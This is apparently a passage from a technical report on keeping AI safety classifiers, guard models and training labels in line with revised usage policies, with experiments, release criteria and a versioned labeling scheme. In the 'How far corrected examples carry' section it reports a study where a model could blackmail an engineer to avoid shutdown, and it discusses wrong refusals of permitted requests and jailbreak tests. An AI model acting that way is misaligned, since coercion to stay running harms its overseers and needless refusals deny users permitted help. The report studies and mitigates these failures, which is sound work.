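If a developer continues training a model on only the changed examples, the model may follow the unchanged rules less reliably. Tencent mostly avoided this by mixing in about 40% of its old data. The experiment in *BabelSafe* mixed in much less old data.

The researchers trained a guard model in two stages. In the first, they left out a randomly chosen 10% of the safety rules, along with the data for those rules. In the second, they trained the model on the omitted rules and about five examples for each earlier rule. For a policy with 200 earlier rules, that would be only about 1,000 old examples.

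The updated model did about equally well on both groups of rules, as shown above. But the paper gives no scores on the earlier rules from before the update, so its results can't rule out some forgetting.

The paper does report results for the late rules from before the second stage, when the model could read each rule in its input but had not trained on it.

| Late rules | Before the update | After |
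|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, simple queries | 77% | 99% |
| Violations caught, harder queries | 72% | 96% |
| Violations caught, responses | 42% | 50% |
| Harmless queries flagged, simple | 9% | 5% |
| Harmless queries flagged, harder | 4% | 18% |

The model caught many more violations but also flagged more of the harder harmless queries, which mention forbidden subjects for a legitimate purpose. A similar effect in a chatbot would make it wrongly refuse more requests that fall close to the new rule. The second stage should therefore include permitted requests that resemble the forbidden ones.

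The experiment added rules and reversed none, so the old data never contradicted the new. In the officer's case, a program that picked five old examples of military requests at random might pick five outdated refusals and teach the model the deleted ban again, so the developer has to check the examples first. The developer should also include refusals close to the changed rule, such as the refusal to choose a building to strike, because new answers to military questions are most likely to weaken those.

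### How far corrected examples carry

No developer can write an example for every request that a revision affects, so the new behavior has to spread to requests outside the training data. The best public evidence on this is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, including one where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

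In the first experiment, fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 situations similar to the tests, each with a response in which the model behaved well, reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses with the preference model the company used in training worked even worse, probably because that model was also poor at judging behavior in such situations. A developer that selects corrected examples with an old reward model could have the same problem.

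Next, they changed the responses by generating them with instructions that led the model to discuss its ethics and values, then removing those instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of data.

Only 3 million tokens of a very different kind of data produced the same improvement. This data consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude drafted each response, then rewrote it with access to the relevant section of its constitution. Without the rewriting step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

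Training on situations like those in the tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice did better in those audits. Training cases that resemble the test cases can therefore hide a problem, because they can raise the test score without much improving behavior elsewhere.

This research dealt with broad ethical failures, but a policy revision may change only one clause. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a weakness to one jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals). The officer's question may be narrow enough for direct training. But if the new answers cover only trucks, the model might still refuse to help with repair schedules.

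Including reasons in the training responses could help the model learn the limits of the new rule. A corrected refusal for the second officer could explain that choosing a building to strike would help to kill people, whereas planning food deliveries would not. If the refusal still reads "I can't help with military matters", the decision is right but the explanation trains the model on the deleted rule.

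Training on chat data may also fail to carry over to agents. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of the original misbehavior to safety data that consisted almost entirely of chat, with no software tools. Adding tool descriptions to the training environments reduced the misbehavior substantially, even though the tools were no help with the requests. A developer who trains a model on chat questions about trucks should therefore test whether it will arrange the convoy when acting as an agent.

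### Deciding whether to release the model

A team should choose its acceptance criteria before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to accept whatever the new model achieves. Wu and colleagues define a model that follows a policy by two conditions:

P(safe response) ≥ 1 − ε, for harmful requests

P(safe and helpful response) ≥ 1 − δ, for harmless requests

Here ε and δ are the error rates that the developer will tolerate. The second condition rules out a model that refuses everything. Wu and colleagues don't recommend values for ε and δ, which should depend on how much harm an error could do. For example, helping someone build a nerve agent is far worse than apologizing unnecessarily.

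A developer might use criteria like these for the military revision. The thresholds are illustrative, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published thresholds for a policy change.

| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Requests that the revision permits | Fewer than 2% wrong refusals, with 95% confidence |
| Nearby requests that remain forbidden | Fewer than 1% harmful answers, with 95% confidence |
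| Requests that the revision doesn't affect | No significant increase in errors |
| Related topics and agent tasks absent from training | The same limits as for the first two groups |
| Jailbreaks | No more successes than against the current model |
| General ability | No loss beyond measurement error |

The model should have to pass every test separately. A larger test is less likely to reject a good model because of one or two unlucky results. With 300 independent prompts, the model could wrongly refuse only one and still meet the 2% limit, but with 1,000 it could wrongly refuse up to 12.

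By these standards, the TRACE models would fail on policy agreement. They would probably also fail the last test, because they lost about 3 points on HellaSwag.

If the new model isn't ready when a loosened rule takes effect, the developer can keep the current model in service for a few more weeks and accept some unnecessary refusals. If the rule was tightened, the developer needs a classifier or another temporary block until the new model is ready.

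### Older models still in service

A developer may keep offering older models after releasing a corrected one because customers have built products around them. There is little public guidance on what to do when these models still follow an old rule, so the following advice is inferred from the methods above.

After loosening a rule, the developer can usually leave an older model unchanged. If the older model still refuses to write openly signed campaign letters for individual voters, for instance, a customer whose use is now allowed can switch to a newer model. The developer should document the difference so that customers don't mistake the refusal for the current rule. A new system prompt may fix some refusals, but the developer should test it before telling customers that the behavior has changed.

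A tightened rule is more urgent. If an older model still writes code to aim a gun after the policy has banned it, the developer can immediately put a current classifier in front of the model. The developer could then patch the model, but the patch might also change answers that customers rely on, so the developer should offer it as a new version and give customers time to test it. If neither measure works well enough, the developer may have to withdraw the model early.

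Customers' fine-tuned versions also inherit the old behavior. Li and colleagues' method might let one patch update many of them, but they tested it only on generally harmful requests, not on a newly changed rule. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people use it.

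## Keeping the rule outside the labels

Relabeling takes so much work because a label records a decision without the rule behind it. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, a traditional safety classifier learns the policy only indirectly, from thousands of labeled examples. Several recent designs store the rule in a form developers can edit directly, such as a text or a library of cases.

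Most of the five systems covered here are classifiers that work beside the main model. CoPE and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard receive the policy as text along with each item they check, while CaseLaw compares each item with labeled cases. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory with a separate entry for each policy. Only PolicyAlign retrains the main model.

| Design | What the developer edits after a revision | Further training | What the edit controls |
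|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE | Policy text | None | Classifier |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Policy text | None | Classifier |
| CaseLaw | Labels of affected cases in a library | None | Classifier |
| PolicyMem | One entry in a memory | Some, for good results | Classifier and a model that rewrites unsafe responses |
| PolicyAlign | Policy text | A short run | Main model |

### CoPE and opposite labels for the same post

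A classifier trained under a single policy can do well without the policy's text, because posts that look hateful usually break the rule. Chakrabarti and colleagues removed this shortcut by training CoPE on the same posts under conflicting policies. Each training example consists of a policy, a post and a label. One policy might ban any slight against a long list of groups, while another bans only threats of violence against a few. A mild insult would violate the first policy but not the second.

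Suppose a classifier ignored the policy and gave this insult the same probability q of being a violation both times. Its loss on the two examples would be

loss = −ln q − ln(1 − q)

The minimum is at q = 0.5, which is a coin toss. The classifier can do better only by using the policy text.

For each of seven subjects, such as hate speech and drug sales, the team wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects they then made three to five small edits to each version, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. This produced about 15 to 25 policies per subject.

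The method fails if a policy is ambiguous, because the classifier can then fall back on guessing what usually counts as offensive. The team therefore tested the wording of each policy before using it:

1. A person drafts the policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. A labeling system built on GPT-4 labels the same posts under each wording.
3. The team reviews only the posts whose two labels differ, and decides which label is more faithful to the draft.
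4. They revise the draft to remove the ambiguity and repeat the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 score above 0.9. (F1 combines precision and recall in one number.)

If a developer ran this check on a new military rule, the labeling system might mark the question about trucks carrying artillery shells "allowed" under one wording and "violation" under the other. The policy team would then have to settle the case in the text of the rule. The check can't catch a mistake that the system makes under both wordings.

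The researchers tested CoPE on posts and policy versions that they had left out of training. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, outside dataset | 84% | 84% |
| Incivility | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

These are good results for a model with 9 billion parameters that answers in under a fifth of a second. The tie on the outside dataset is probably the fairest comparison, since the other test sets came from the same labeling process as CoPE's training data. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

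The tests used new versions of policies on familiar subjects, so they don't show how CoPE would apply a rule on an unfamiliar one, such as military logistics. Chakrabarti and colleagues also covered only English, yes-or-no labels, and policies that a reader can apply from the text alone. They left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intends. Many usage rules depend on facts outside the text. For example, a script for a call to voters doesn't show whether the campaign will disclose that the caller is a machine.

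### Old labels as training data

For a classifier trained this way, an old label stays correct after a policy revision if the dataset stores the old policy with it. The army officer's truck question should still be labeled "violation" under the text of the military ban and "allowed" under the text that replaced it. Together the two examples teach the classifier to use the policy it receives. *CARE* keeps old customer-service examples for a similar reason.

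In the invented golden set of 500 examples, the revision changed 64 labels. Each of the 64 gives the developer a pair of examples with opposite labels, one under each policy. The other 436 have the same label under both policies, so they show much less about how the policies differ. A developer who overwrites the old labels therefore loses the most useful pairs.

The stored text has to be the rule that labelers followed, which may be an internal guideline rather than the published policy. If OpenAI's labelers never applied the military ban, pairing their labels with the ban's wording would teach a classifier to misread the rule. The classifier also has to receive a policy every time it runs. An ordinary chatbot receives no such text, so the old refusal in its training data is still outdated.

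### What OpenAI reported about changing policies without retraining

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download, on October 29, 2025, the same day it merged its usage policies. Each takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons about them in writing, and gives a verdict. The models are open versions of an approach OpenAI developed for Safety Reasoner, an internal tool it trained with reinforcement learning to match the judgments of human experts.

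OpenAI reported that it can change Safety Reasoner's policies in production without retraining, and faster than it could retrain a classifier. When it launches a model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. OpenAI didn't say how long a change takes or how accurate the tool is right after one. By March 2026 it was also publishing policies as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, beginning with the teen safety rules in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

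OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results from an internal test in which each model received several policies at once and got credit for an item only if its verdicts under all of them matched a golden set.

| Model | Items with every verdict right |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
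| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |

The strict scoring makes these numbers look worse than they are. If each item had five policies and errors were independent, 52.2% would mean that Safety Reasoner was right about 88% of the time on each policy. OpenAI doesn't give the actual number. The test doesn't measure whether a model changes its verdict when someone edits a policy.

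In another test, OpenAI ran the models on a 2022 moderation dataset using its internal policies. It had to adapt one policy because the rule had changed since then, while the dataset's labels had stayed the same.

Even with the policy in the input, other parts of the system can go out of date. Safety Reasoner is slow and uses a lot of computing power, and in some recent launches safety reasoning took as much as 16% of the total. So in fields such as biology, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner reviews. Suppose a developer with this arrangement adds aiming software to its weapons policy. If the small classifier treats code for a moving camera mount as ordinary programming, a request for that code never reaches the model that has the updated policy.

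OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer that keeps such a classifier for a difficult subject has to relabel its training data when the policy changes. The written reasoning from gpt-oss-safeguard isn't a reliable record of the rule the model applied, because it can include invented language that doesn't match the policy.

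### CaseLaw's library of past decisions

CaseLaw, the moderation system at Xiaohongshu, stores its policy as a library of decided cases. It classifies a new post in four steps:

1. A model called NoteCap extracts the post's topic, main claim and most suspicious phrases.
2. Another model converts these into an embedding.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in the library.
4. Each of these cases votes for its own label if its similarity to the post exceeds a threshold set for that case. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a human.

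Lu and colleagues trained NoteCap once, on 100,000 annotated posts, and kept both models fixed. After a policy change, moderators edit the labels of the affected cases, and the next vote uses the new labels.

The team's test on 50,000 posts, described earlier, shows how well this works for a loosened rule. Experts had sorted the posts into four risk levels. The new exemptions, which also covered constructive advice and legal education, lowered the level of 10,000 posts. The table adds recall and a comparison system, Class-RAG, a fine-tuned classifier that also receives similar labeled examples. All figures are averages over the four levels.

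| System | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 66.0% | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 65.1% | 76.6% | 65.6% |

CaseLaw's own scores are good evidence that new labels can take effect without retraining. The comparison with the fine-tuned model is less convincing. The revision changed a fifth of the labels, so a model still using the old labels would lose about a fifth of its correct answers. Its recall would drop from 76.6% to roughly 61%, or slightly higher if some of its old mistakes matched the new labels, and the reported 65.6% is not much above that. The paper doesn't state that the researchers retrained this model on the new labels, and if they didn't, they compared an updated system with an outdated one.

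CaseLaw saves computing time but not much labeling. The full library had 40,000 cases, so if a fifth of their labels changed, moderators would have about 8,000 to correct.

The vote makes scattered mistakes less harmful. Suppose all 16 cases closest to the officer's question should now be labeled "allowed", but the moderators missed a random fifth of the affected cases. The outdated labels would tie or win the vote only about 0.7% of the time, whereas a model fine-tuned on the same labels would learn to refuse about 20% of such questions. However, if the missed cases are all in the same slang, the system will retrieve mostly cases with outdated labels for a question in that slang, and the outdated label will win.

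A library also has to be large and balanced. The average F1 score was 83.8% with 40,000 cases but 64.0% with 1,000. It fell to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest. A policy revision can move many cases from one label to another, so the team should check the balance afterward.

The thresholds can also become outdated, because the team set them using posts labeled under the policy of the time. NoteCap could be harder to fix, because correcting the labels won't help if a new exemption depends on a detail that NoteCap leaves out, such as whether the trucks carry rations or shells.

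### PolicyMem and new entries in a memory

PolicyMem turns each policy's description into eight directions in a 256-dimensional space. It also turns each prompt and response into a vector of length 1 in that space, then measures how much of the vector lies along the policy's directions:

score for policy p = ‖U_pᵀz‖²

Here z is the vector for the prompt and response, and the columns of U_p are the policy's directions. The score is always between 0 and 1. In a simplified example with three dimensions and one direction per policy, a weapons policy has the direction (1, 0, 0) and a fraud policy has (0, 0, 1). A case at (0.6, 0, 0.8) would score 0.36 for weapons and 0.64 for fraud. The system uses a summary of all the scores to decide whether the response is safe.

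To add a policy, the developer writes a description, and the system computes a new entry without changing the others. Bei and colleagues tested this with the 20 policies of the safety dataset Aegis 2.0. The system used no labeled examples from that dataset, and its score for detecting unsafe responses was 92% of the score of a reference version trained on all the datasets together.

Identifying which policy a response violated was much harder. The system started at 0.271 on a scale where 1 means the violated policies always rank first. It needed 50 labeled examples per new policy to reach 93% of the reference version's score.

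The new entries may have contributed little to the 92%. Safety datasets tend to cover similar harms, such as violence and hate, so the system could probably recognize many of the unsafe responses from what it had already learned. A rule with no close counterpart in those datasets, such as Anthropic's ban on planting disguised content for search engines, would be a better test.

In a separate experiment, the researchers added five datasets one after another, and the memory grew from 14 policies to 77. By the end, scores for detecting unsafe responses in the four earlier datasets had fallen by an average of only 1.6%. But each addition involved training on newly labeled data mixed with examples kept from earlier datasets, so the small loss is not evidence that a developer can add policies without labels. The kept examples can also become outdated.

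Both experiments add policies without revising or deleting any. A developer could delete the entry for military use without changing the rest, but the officer's question might still score high under the entry for violence if the system had been trained on data in which military questions were labeled unsafe.

### PolicyAlign and training from the policy text

As described earlier, PolicyAlign trains a model (the student) to imitate a copy of itself that can see the policy (the teacher), so it needs no labeled dataset. Its loss compares the two models' probabilities at each token:

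loss = sum over tokens of D_KL(student ‖ teacher with policy)

The loss is large where the student assigns a high probability to a token and the teacher assigns it a low one. Suppose a reply can begin in only two ways, and the student produces the forbidden one 90% of the time while the teacher produces it 10% of the time. The first token then adds 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76, to the loss. It adds nothing when the two models' probabilities match.

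In the results given earlier, the trained 7-billion-parameter model gave fewer unsafe responses than the untrained one did with the policy in its system prompt. A likely reason is that the teacher improves during training too, because its weights are a running average of the student's.

Wu and colleagues report that training took about 10 GPU hours for this model and 16 for one twice its size. The larger model's unsafe responses fell from 23.9% to 3.0%, but its compliance with harmless prompts that sound dangerous also fell, from 96.4% to 90.4%. When a filter selected the training prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model resisted 87.6% of the attacks in one jailbreak test, compared with 74.1% when the researchers chose prompts at random. In a test of a financial policy, the trained model answered 99.3% of harmless questions, while a model fine-tuned on demonstrations answered 85.6%.

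None of these experiments loosened a rule. Wu and colleagues tested only single-turn text conversations, with policies they had rewritten as clear instructions. They left policy versions and conflicts between policies to future work.

PolicyAlign also puts the rule back into the weights, so the next revision requires new prompts and another training run.

### What a new classifier rule can't change

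When a classifier screens prompts before the main model, the officer gets an answer only if the classifier allows the question and the model answers it:

P(answer) = P(classifier allows) × P(model answers an allowed question)

Suppose that under the old military ban, the classifier allowed 10% of supply questions and the model answered 5% of those. The table shows the effect of updating each part, assuming the model treats newly allowed questions like the others.

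| Update | Classifier allows | Model answers | Officer gets an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Classifier only | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Main model only | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Both | 100% | 95% | 95% |

If the main model still refuses 95% of the time after a rule is loosened, the officer still gets a refusal 95% of the time, even with a perfect classifier. After a rule is tightened, if the main model still writes scripts for deceptive calls 95% of the time but the classifier blocks 98% of the requests, only 1.9% of requests get a script.

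OpenAI's own safeguards have this structure. OpenAI trains its main reasoning models on its safety policies and adds classifiers as further protection, so editing Safety Reasoner's text doesn't change what the main models learned to refuse. PolicyMem's rewriting model wouldn't help the officer either, because it revises only responses that the system considers unsafe, and an apology would normally pass as safe.

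A developer could put the new policy in the main model's system prompt, but earlier training can override it, as the eBay study of alignment inertia found. Training a chatbot the way Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE might make it follow such a prompt more reliably. The training data would include the officer's question twice, once with the old ban and an apology, and once with the new policy and the answer "eight trucks". None of the five designs tests this on a chatbot's refusals.

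A model that applies whatever policy it receives could also be misused. Chakrabarti and colleagues warn that a government could use a classifier like theirs to enforce censorship. A chatbot with the same flexibility might help build a nerve agent if someone gave it a policy that allowed this. A developer would therefore want this flexibility only for rules that it expects to change or to vary between customers.

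These classifiers can still make updating the main model less work. After editing the policy text, a developer can use one to relabel old examples or to score responses during reinforcement learning, much as OpenAI's rule-based rewards use a grader. The main model still has to be trained with the new labels or scores before the officer gets an answer.

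## Recording which policy version each label follows

A versioned dataset stores each label together with the rule that the labeler applied. Staff should be able to answer four questions from its records alone:

- Which label was right on a given date?
- Which examples might a change to one clause affect?
- Which models trained on those examples?
- If a deleted rule returns, which labels should return with it?

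OpenAI and Anthropic don't describe their internal records in their published policies, so the format below is an inference from what these questions require.

### A minimal record

Each row holds one decision about one example.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Example | An identifier for the stored prompt and responses |
| Label | The decision, such as "refuse" or "allow" |
| Policy version | Whose policy the labeler applied, and which version |
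| Clause | The clauses behind the label |
| In force from | The date that version took effect |
| Entered | The date somebody added the row |
| Labeler | The person or model that made the decision |
| Reason | Why the label changed, or why it stayed the same |
| Replaces | The earlier row, if there is one |

The clause field is the hardest to fill in because Anthropic's clauses are unnumbered bullet points whose positions change. According to Rijo, the 2026 revision increased the number of sections of general prohibitions from 14 to 15. A clause's position is therefore a poor identifier, and the developer needs to give each clause a permanent name, such as "campaign targeting".

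One clause is enough to justify a refusal, but an "allow" label is correct only if no clause forbids the request. The row for an "allow" example should therefore list every clause the labeler considered, so that a search by clause finds the example when one of those clauses becomes stricter.

The labeler field matters because labels can change even when the rule doesn't. The labels in *BabelSafe* come from five models that judged each item against a written rule, and human annotators who checked a sample agreed with the labels only 81.6% of the time on average. If a label changes after a revision, the team needs to know whether a change in the rule or a change of labeler caused it.

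To change a label, staff add a new row that replaces the old one, which they never edit. A model trained last spring learned from the labels as they stood then, and if someone has since overwritten them, nobody can explain the model's refusals from the data. The team can also use the old row to undo a mistaken correction or to train a classifier that takes the policy as input. The record has no field for the date a rule ended, because staff would have to go back and edit the old row to fill it in. A query can get that date from the start date of the next version.

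### Why each row has two dates

Teams rarely enter a label on the day the rule it follows takes effect. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish revisions about a month ahead, so a team can enter some labels before the rule applies, but it will enter others after.

OpenAI's changelog uses the same date field for a publication date in one entry and an effective date in another. OpenAI dated the latest entry October 21, 2026, when it published the revision, and added in the text that the changes would take effect on November 20. The previous entry gives only the effective date, October 29, 2025, so a reader could assume that the merged policy was also published that day. A printout of OpenAI's policy page stamped October 3, 2025 already lists October 29 as the effective date, so the company had published the text at least 26 days before it took effect.

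The policy tracker ConductAtlas records the date its program captured a policy separately from the date printed in the document. In its record *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, the capture date is October 21, 2026, and the printed date is November 12. The record also contains a hash, a short code computed from the text. Altering the copy would change the hash, so later alterations are easy to detect.

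With both dates in each row, a query can find the label for an example on date D, using only what the dataset contained on date K:

1. Take the example's rows with "in force from" no later than D and "entered" no later than K.
2. Keep those with the latest "in force from" date.
3. If more than one is left, take the one entered last.

The third step handles corrections, where a labeler made a mistake and somebody added a better label under the same policy.

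### Two election requests under three sets of rules

Suppose a dataset contains two prompts from a town council campaign. In the first, the candidate asks for a stump speech, the standard speech a politician gives at every stop. In the second, the campaign asks for scripts that volunteers will read at the door, tailored to each household's voting record, which comes from a public list of who voted in which elections. The speech and scripts are honest, and the volunteers say whom they work for.

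The table shows the labels these prompts would get if a developer applied Anthropic's usage policies directly. Anthropic has not said that its labelers did so, and its behavior specification could call for different answers. The entry dates are invented.

| Row | Example | Label | In force from | Clauses | Entered | Replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speech | Refuse | June 2024 | Promoting a candidate | Mar 3, 2025 | |
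| 2 | Scripts | Refuse | June 2024 | Promoting a candidate | Mar 3, 2025 | |
| 3 | Speech | Allow | Sept 15, 2025 | Checked: deception | Sept 3, 2025 | 1 |
| 4 | Scripts | Refuse | Sept 15, 2025 | Campaign targeting | Sept 3, 2025 | 2 |
| 5 | Speech | Allow | Nov 12, 2026 | Checked: deception | Nov 9, 2026 | 3 |
| 6 | Scripts | Allow | Nov 12, 2026 | Checked: deception, privacy, surveillance | Nov 23, 2026 | 4 |

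Recording a label's policy version as "June 2024" would be too vague, because two versions of Anthropic's usage policy took effect that month, on June 6 and June 26.

Querying the finished table by date gives these results:

| Date | Speech | Scripts |
|---|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Refuse (row 1) | Refuse (row 2) |
| October 15, 2025 | Allow (row 3) | Refuse (row 4) |
| December 1, 2026 | Allow (row 5) | Allow (row 6) |

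Anthropic announced the looser rules on August 15, 2025, but they did not yet apply on August 20.

Row 4 has the same label as row 2 but a different reason for it. The row is still needed because it is the only one that cites the targeting clause. When Anthropic deleted that clause in 2026, a search for the clause would have found the scripts through row 4. Without row 4, the records would still have attributed the refusal to a ban that ended in 2025.

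The label for row 6 depends on where the campaign got its data, because the privacy and surveillance rules in Anthropic's current policy still apply. Those rules probably don't cover a public list of who voted. If the campaign had instead tailored its scripts to a secretly compiled list of the meetings each resident attends, the label would be "refuse".

In this example, the team entered row 6 eleven days after the new policy took effect. Suppose the developer had built a training set on November 16. A query with both dates set to November 16 returns row 4, "refuse", which is what the model learned. Keeping the same policy date but including everything entered by December 1 returns row 6, "allow", which is what it should have learned. If the rows had only an entry date, the refusals from those eleven days would appear to have been correct. An effective date alone would make it look as if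 the model had trained on "allow", leaving its refusals unexplained.

A team can use the same query to prepare for a future release. On November 10, 2026, staff training a model for December could request the labels that would apply on December 1. They would get row 5 for the speech and row 4 for the scripts. Since row 4 belongs to the 2025 policy, they would also see that nobody had yet checked the scripts against the new policy.

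### Tracing models and restoring a rule

The developer needs a second table, with a row for each training run, to find the models that learned from a label. Each row should list the examples the run used, the two query dates, the starting checkpoint, and any graders or teacher models. Because nobody edits the label rows, the developer can rebuild the set of labels from the list of examples and the dates, then check the copy against a hash of the original file.

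The search has to trace how models derive from one another. Suppose model A was trained on row 4, model B started from A's weights, and model C was trained on B's responses. B and C may refuse the canvassing scripts even though their own training data didn't include row 4.

Companies add and remove rules on the same subject over time. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses from running targeted campaigns. Two years later, the company adopted the targeting clause that it has now deleted.

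Suppose Anthropic restored that clause on March 1, 2027. The team would search for rows that cite "campaign targeting" and find row 4. They would compare row 4 with the restored wording, which might differ from the old, and add row 7 with the label "refuse", the new date, and "targeting ban restored" as the reason. If the dataset kept the refusal that went with row 4, the team could use it again.

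Reloading the whole October 2025 dataset would be quicker, but it would undo every other correction made since. For instance, it would bring back any approvals of fake product reviews that the team had corrected under the newer section on deceptive campaigns. It would also drop all the examples written after that date. Those examples have no label under the targeting ban, so the team has to search them separately for cases the restored clause covers.

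### What developers record in public

Outsiders can reconstruct much of the policies' history, because Anthropic and OpenAI each give the current policy's effective date and link to the previous version. Following a single rule from one version to the next is harder. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) summarizes the latest revision in four points, one of which is that the company clarified its protections for children and teens, but it doesn't show the old wording beside the new. Neither company's policy pages match old clauses or old labels to new ones.

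Such a mapping is not hard to draw up. The table below compares the categories in Anthropic's June 2024 policy with the current ones for some of the uses it considers high-risk, for which customers must arrange human review.

| June 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finance, including loan approvals | Finance; credit |
| Employment and housing | Employment; housing |
| Healthcare | Medical; healthcare access |
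| Media or professional journalistic content | None |

A program can't convert the tag "finance" because a question about buying shares now belongs in one category and a loan decision in another. These categories mostly set duties for customers, so few changes should affect a model's answers. But splitting a dataset's harm categories would create the same work.

Meta's Llama Guard models have that kind of dependency because, as *BabelSafe* notes, they sort content into a fixed set of general risk categories. If a new release inserted a category into a numbered list, the later numbers would shift, and a label stored as "category 5" would refer to different harms in the two releases. The version number in the name of Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-Guard-Dataset-v3 identifies the release but not the labels that changed. Anyone combining two releases would need a table that matches their categories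 and, for examples in both, shows the old label next to the new one. Pinterest's paired labels are a mapping of this sort, though for a website's moderation rules.

OpenAI has published more about its behavior specification. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company released the specification's source and a set of test prompts for anyone to use, and said it planned to keep publishing new versions. According to the repository's description, OpenAI archives every version released since February 12, 2025, and tags each file of prompts with the passage it tests. If OpenAI rewrites a passage, an outsider can look up the prompts that the change might affect. These tags are the closest public equivalent of the clause field, but they cover test prompts, not training data. To map old labels to new ones, a reader would also need the right answer to each prompt under both versions.

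*BabelSafe* also links training examples to rules. It used a model to extract rules from 17 regulatory sources, then generated queries from each rule. Repeating the extraction five times in each of five languages preserved the meaning of 98.6% of the rules on average, so about one rule in 70 changed although the regulation had not. A developer that extracts rules this way should save them and, after an amendment, repeat the extraction only for the amended articles. Otherwise some labels will change even where the regulation has not.

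Summaries of policy changes can also introduce errors. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic's policy "now explicitly prohibits weapons development", but the June 2024 version had already banned designing and producing weapons. A team that filled in the reason field from such summaries would record changes that never happened.

### How the records go wrong

If someone changes the policy version from "2025" to "2026" in every row after a revision but leaves the labels alone, the dataset will appear to follow the new policy even where its labels are out of date. The team will also have lost the information it needed to find those labels.

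Carrying labels over is sometimes right. If OpenAI's October 2025 update on legal advice was mostly a change in wording, as Bloomberg Government described it, old labels on legal questions could stay the same. A team with 200,000 examples also can't reread them all after each revision, but it can add rows for the unreviewed ones with a reason such as "carried over, outside the search results". If the search later turns out to have been too narrow, the team can check those rows.

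Merging datasets can mix the rules of different companies. In December 2026, for example, the canvassing scripts would be labeled "refuse" under OpenAI's campaigning rules and "allow" under Anthropic's. Suppose two datasets share 1,000 such prompts with opposite labels, and deduplication keeps one copy of each at random. About 500 refusals and 500 approvals would remain, and a model that couldn't tell the two groups apart would learn to refuse half the time. The policy version field therefore has to include the company's name. The team should choose one policy and relabel the conflicting examples before removing duplicates.

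Test sets also need a record of which policy version their labels follow, but a team may forget them when it corrects its training data. Anthropic first wrote about its approach to election testing in 2024, when its rules still banned the campaign content that its 2026 test treats as legitimate. A comparison of its scores over time could therefore mix two definitions of a right answer. If the developer saves the answer key's version with each score, anyone can see whether two scores are comparable.

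Old data can also return after the team has corrected it. A training mixture lists datasets and the share of the training data each supplies. Suppose an engineer starts a project in December 2026 by copying a mixture from 2025 that points to a file exported that October. The file still has a refusal for the canvassing scripts, because rows added to the main dataset never reach it.

A training mixture should select its data with a dated query instead of naming a fixed file. The training program can also stop if it finds a row from an older policy version than the one the new model should follow. Neither measure catches a copy that has lost its version field. The team can find exact copies by comparing the hashes of incoming examples with those of retired ones, but a reworded copy will have a different hash.

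### The cost of keeping everything

The rows take up little space. At 500 bytes each, new rows for 200,000 examples add 100 megabytes per revision. The examples are a bigger problem, because some are dangerous and others contain personal information.

A developer needs examples of bad responses to train a reward model to recognize them, and for a weapons prompt these may include working instructions. An archive that never discards anything collects such responses in one place, where a thief or a careless employee could do more damage. Storing the text separately from the label rows reduces the risk because most staff can then run queries without access to the text. Child sexual abuse material, which Anthropic and OpenAI both say they report to outside authorities, shouldn't be kept in a searchable training archive at all.

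Developers may keep examples from real conversations only for a limited time. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Announces Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, Anthropic keeps new or resumed chats for five years if the user allows training on them, and for 30 days otherwise. Anthropic updates its usage policy each year, so a chat kept for five years could go through about five revisions. A request for canvassing scripts might also contain the names and voting records of neighbors who never gave consent.

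When a developer has to delete a conversation, it can remove the text but keep the row and note the deletion there. ConductAtlas similarly keeps a correction log of clauses that it published and later withheld. The developer can still trace which models trained on the deleted example, but it can no longer relabel the example or rebuild the exact training set. It can avoid much of this trouble by rewriting each conversation to replace the real households with invented ones before adding it to the dataset.
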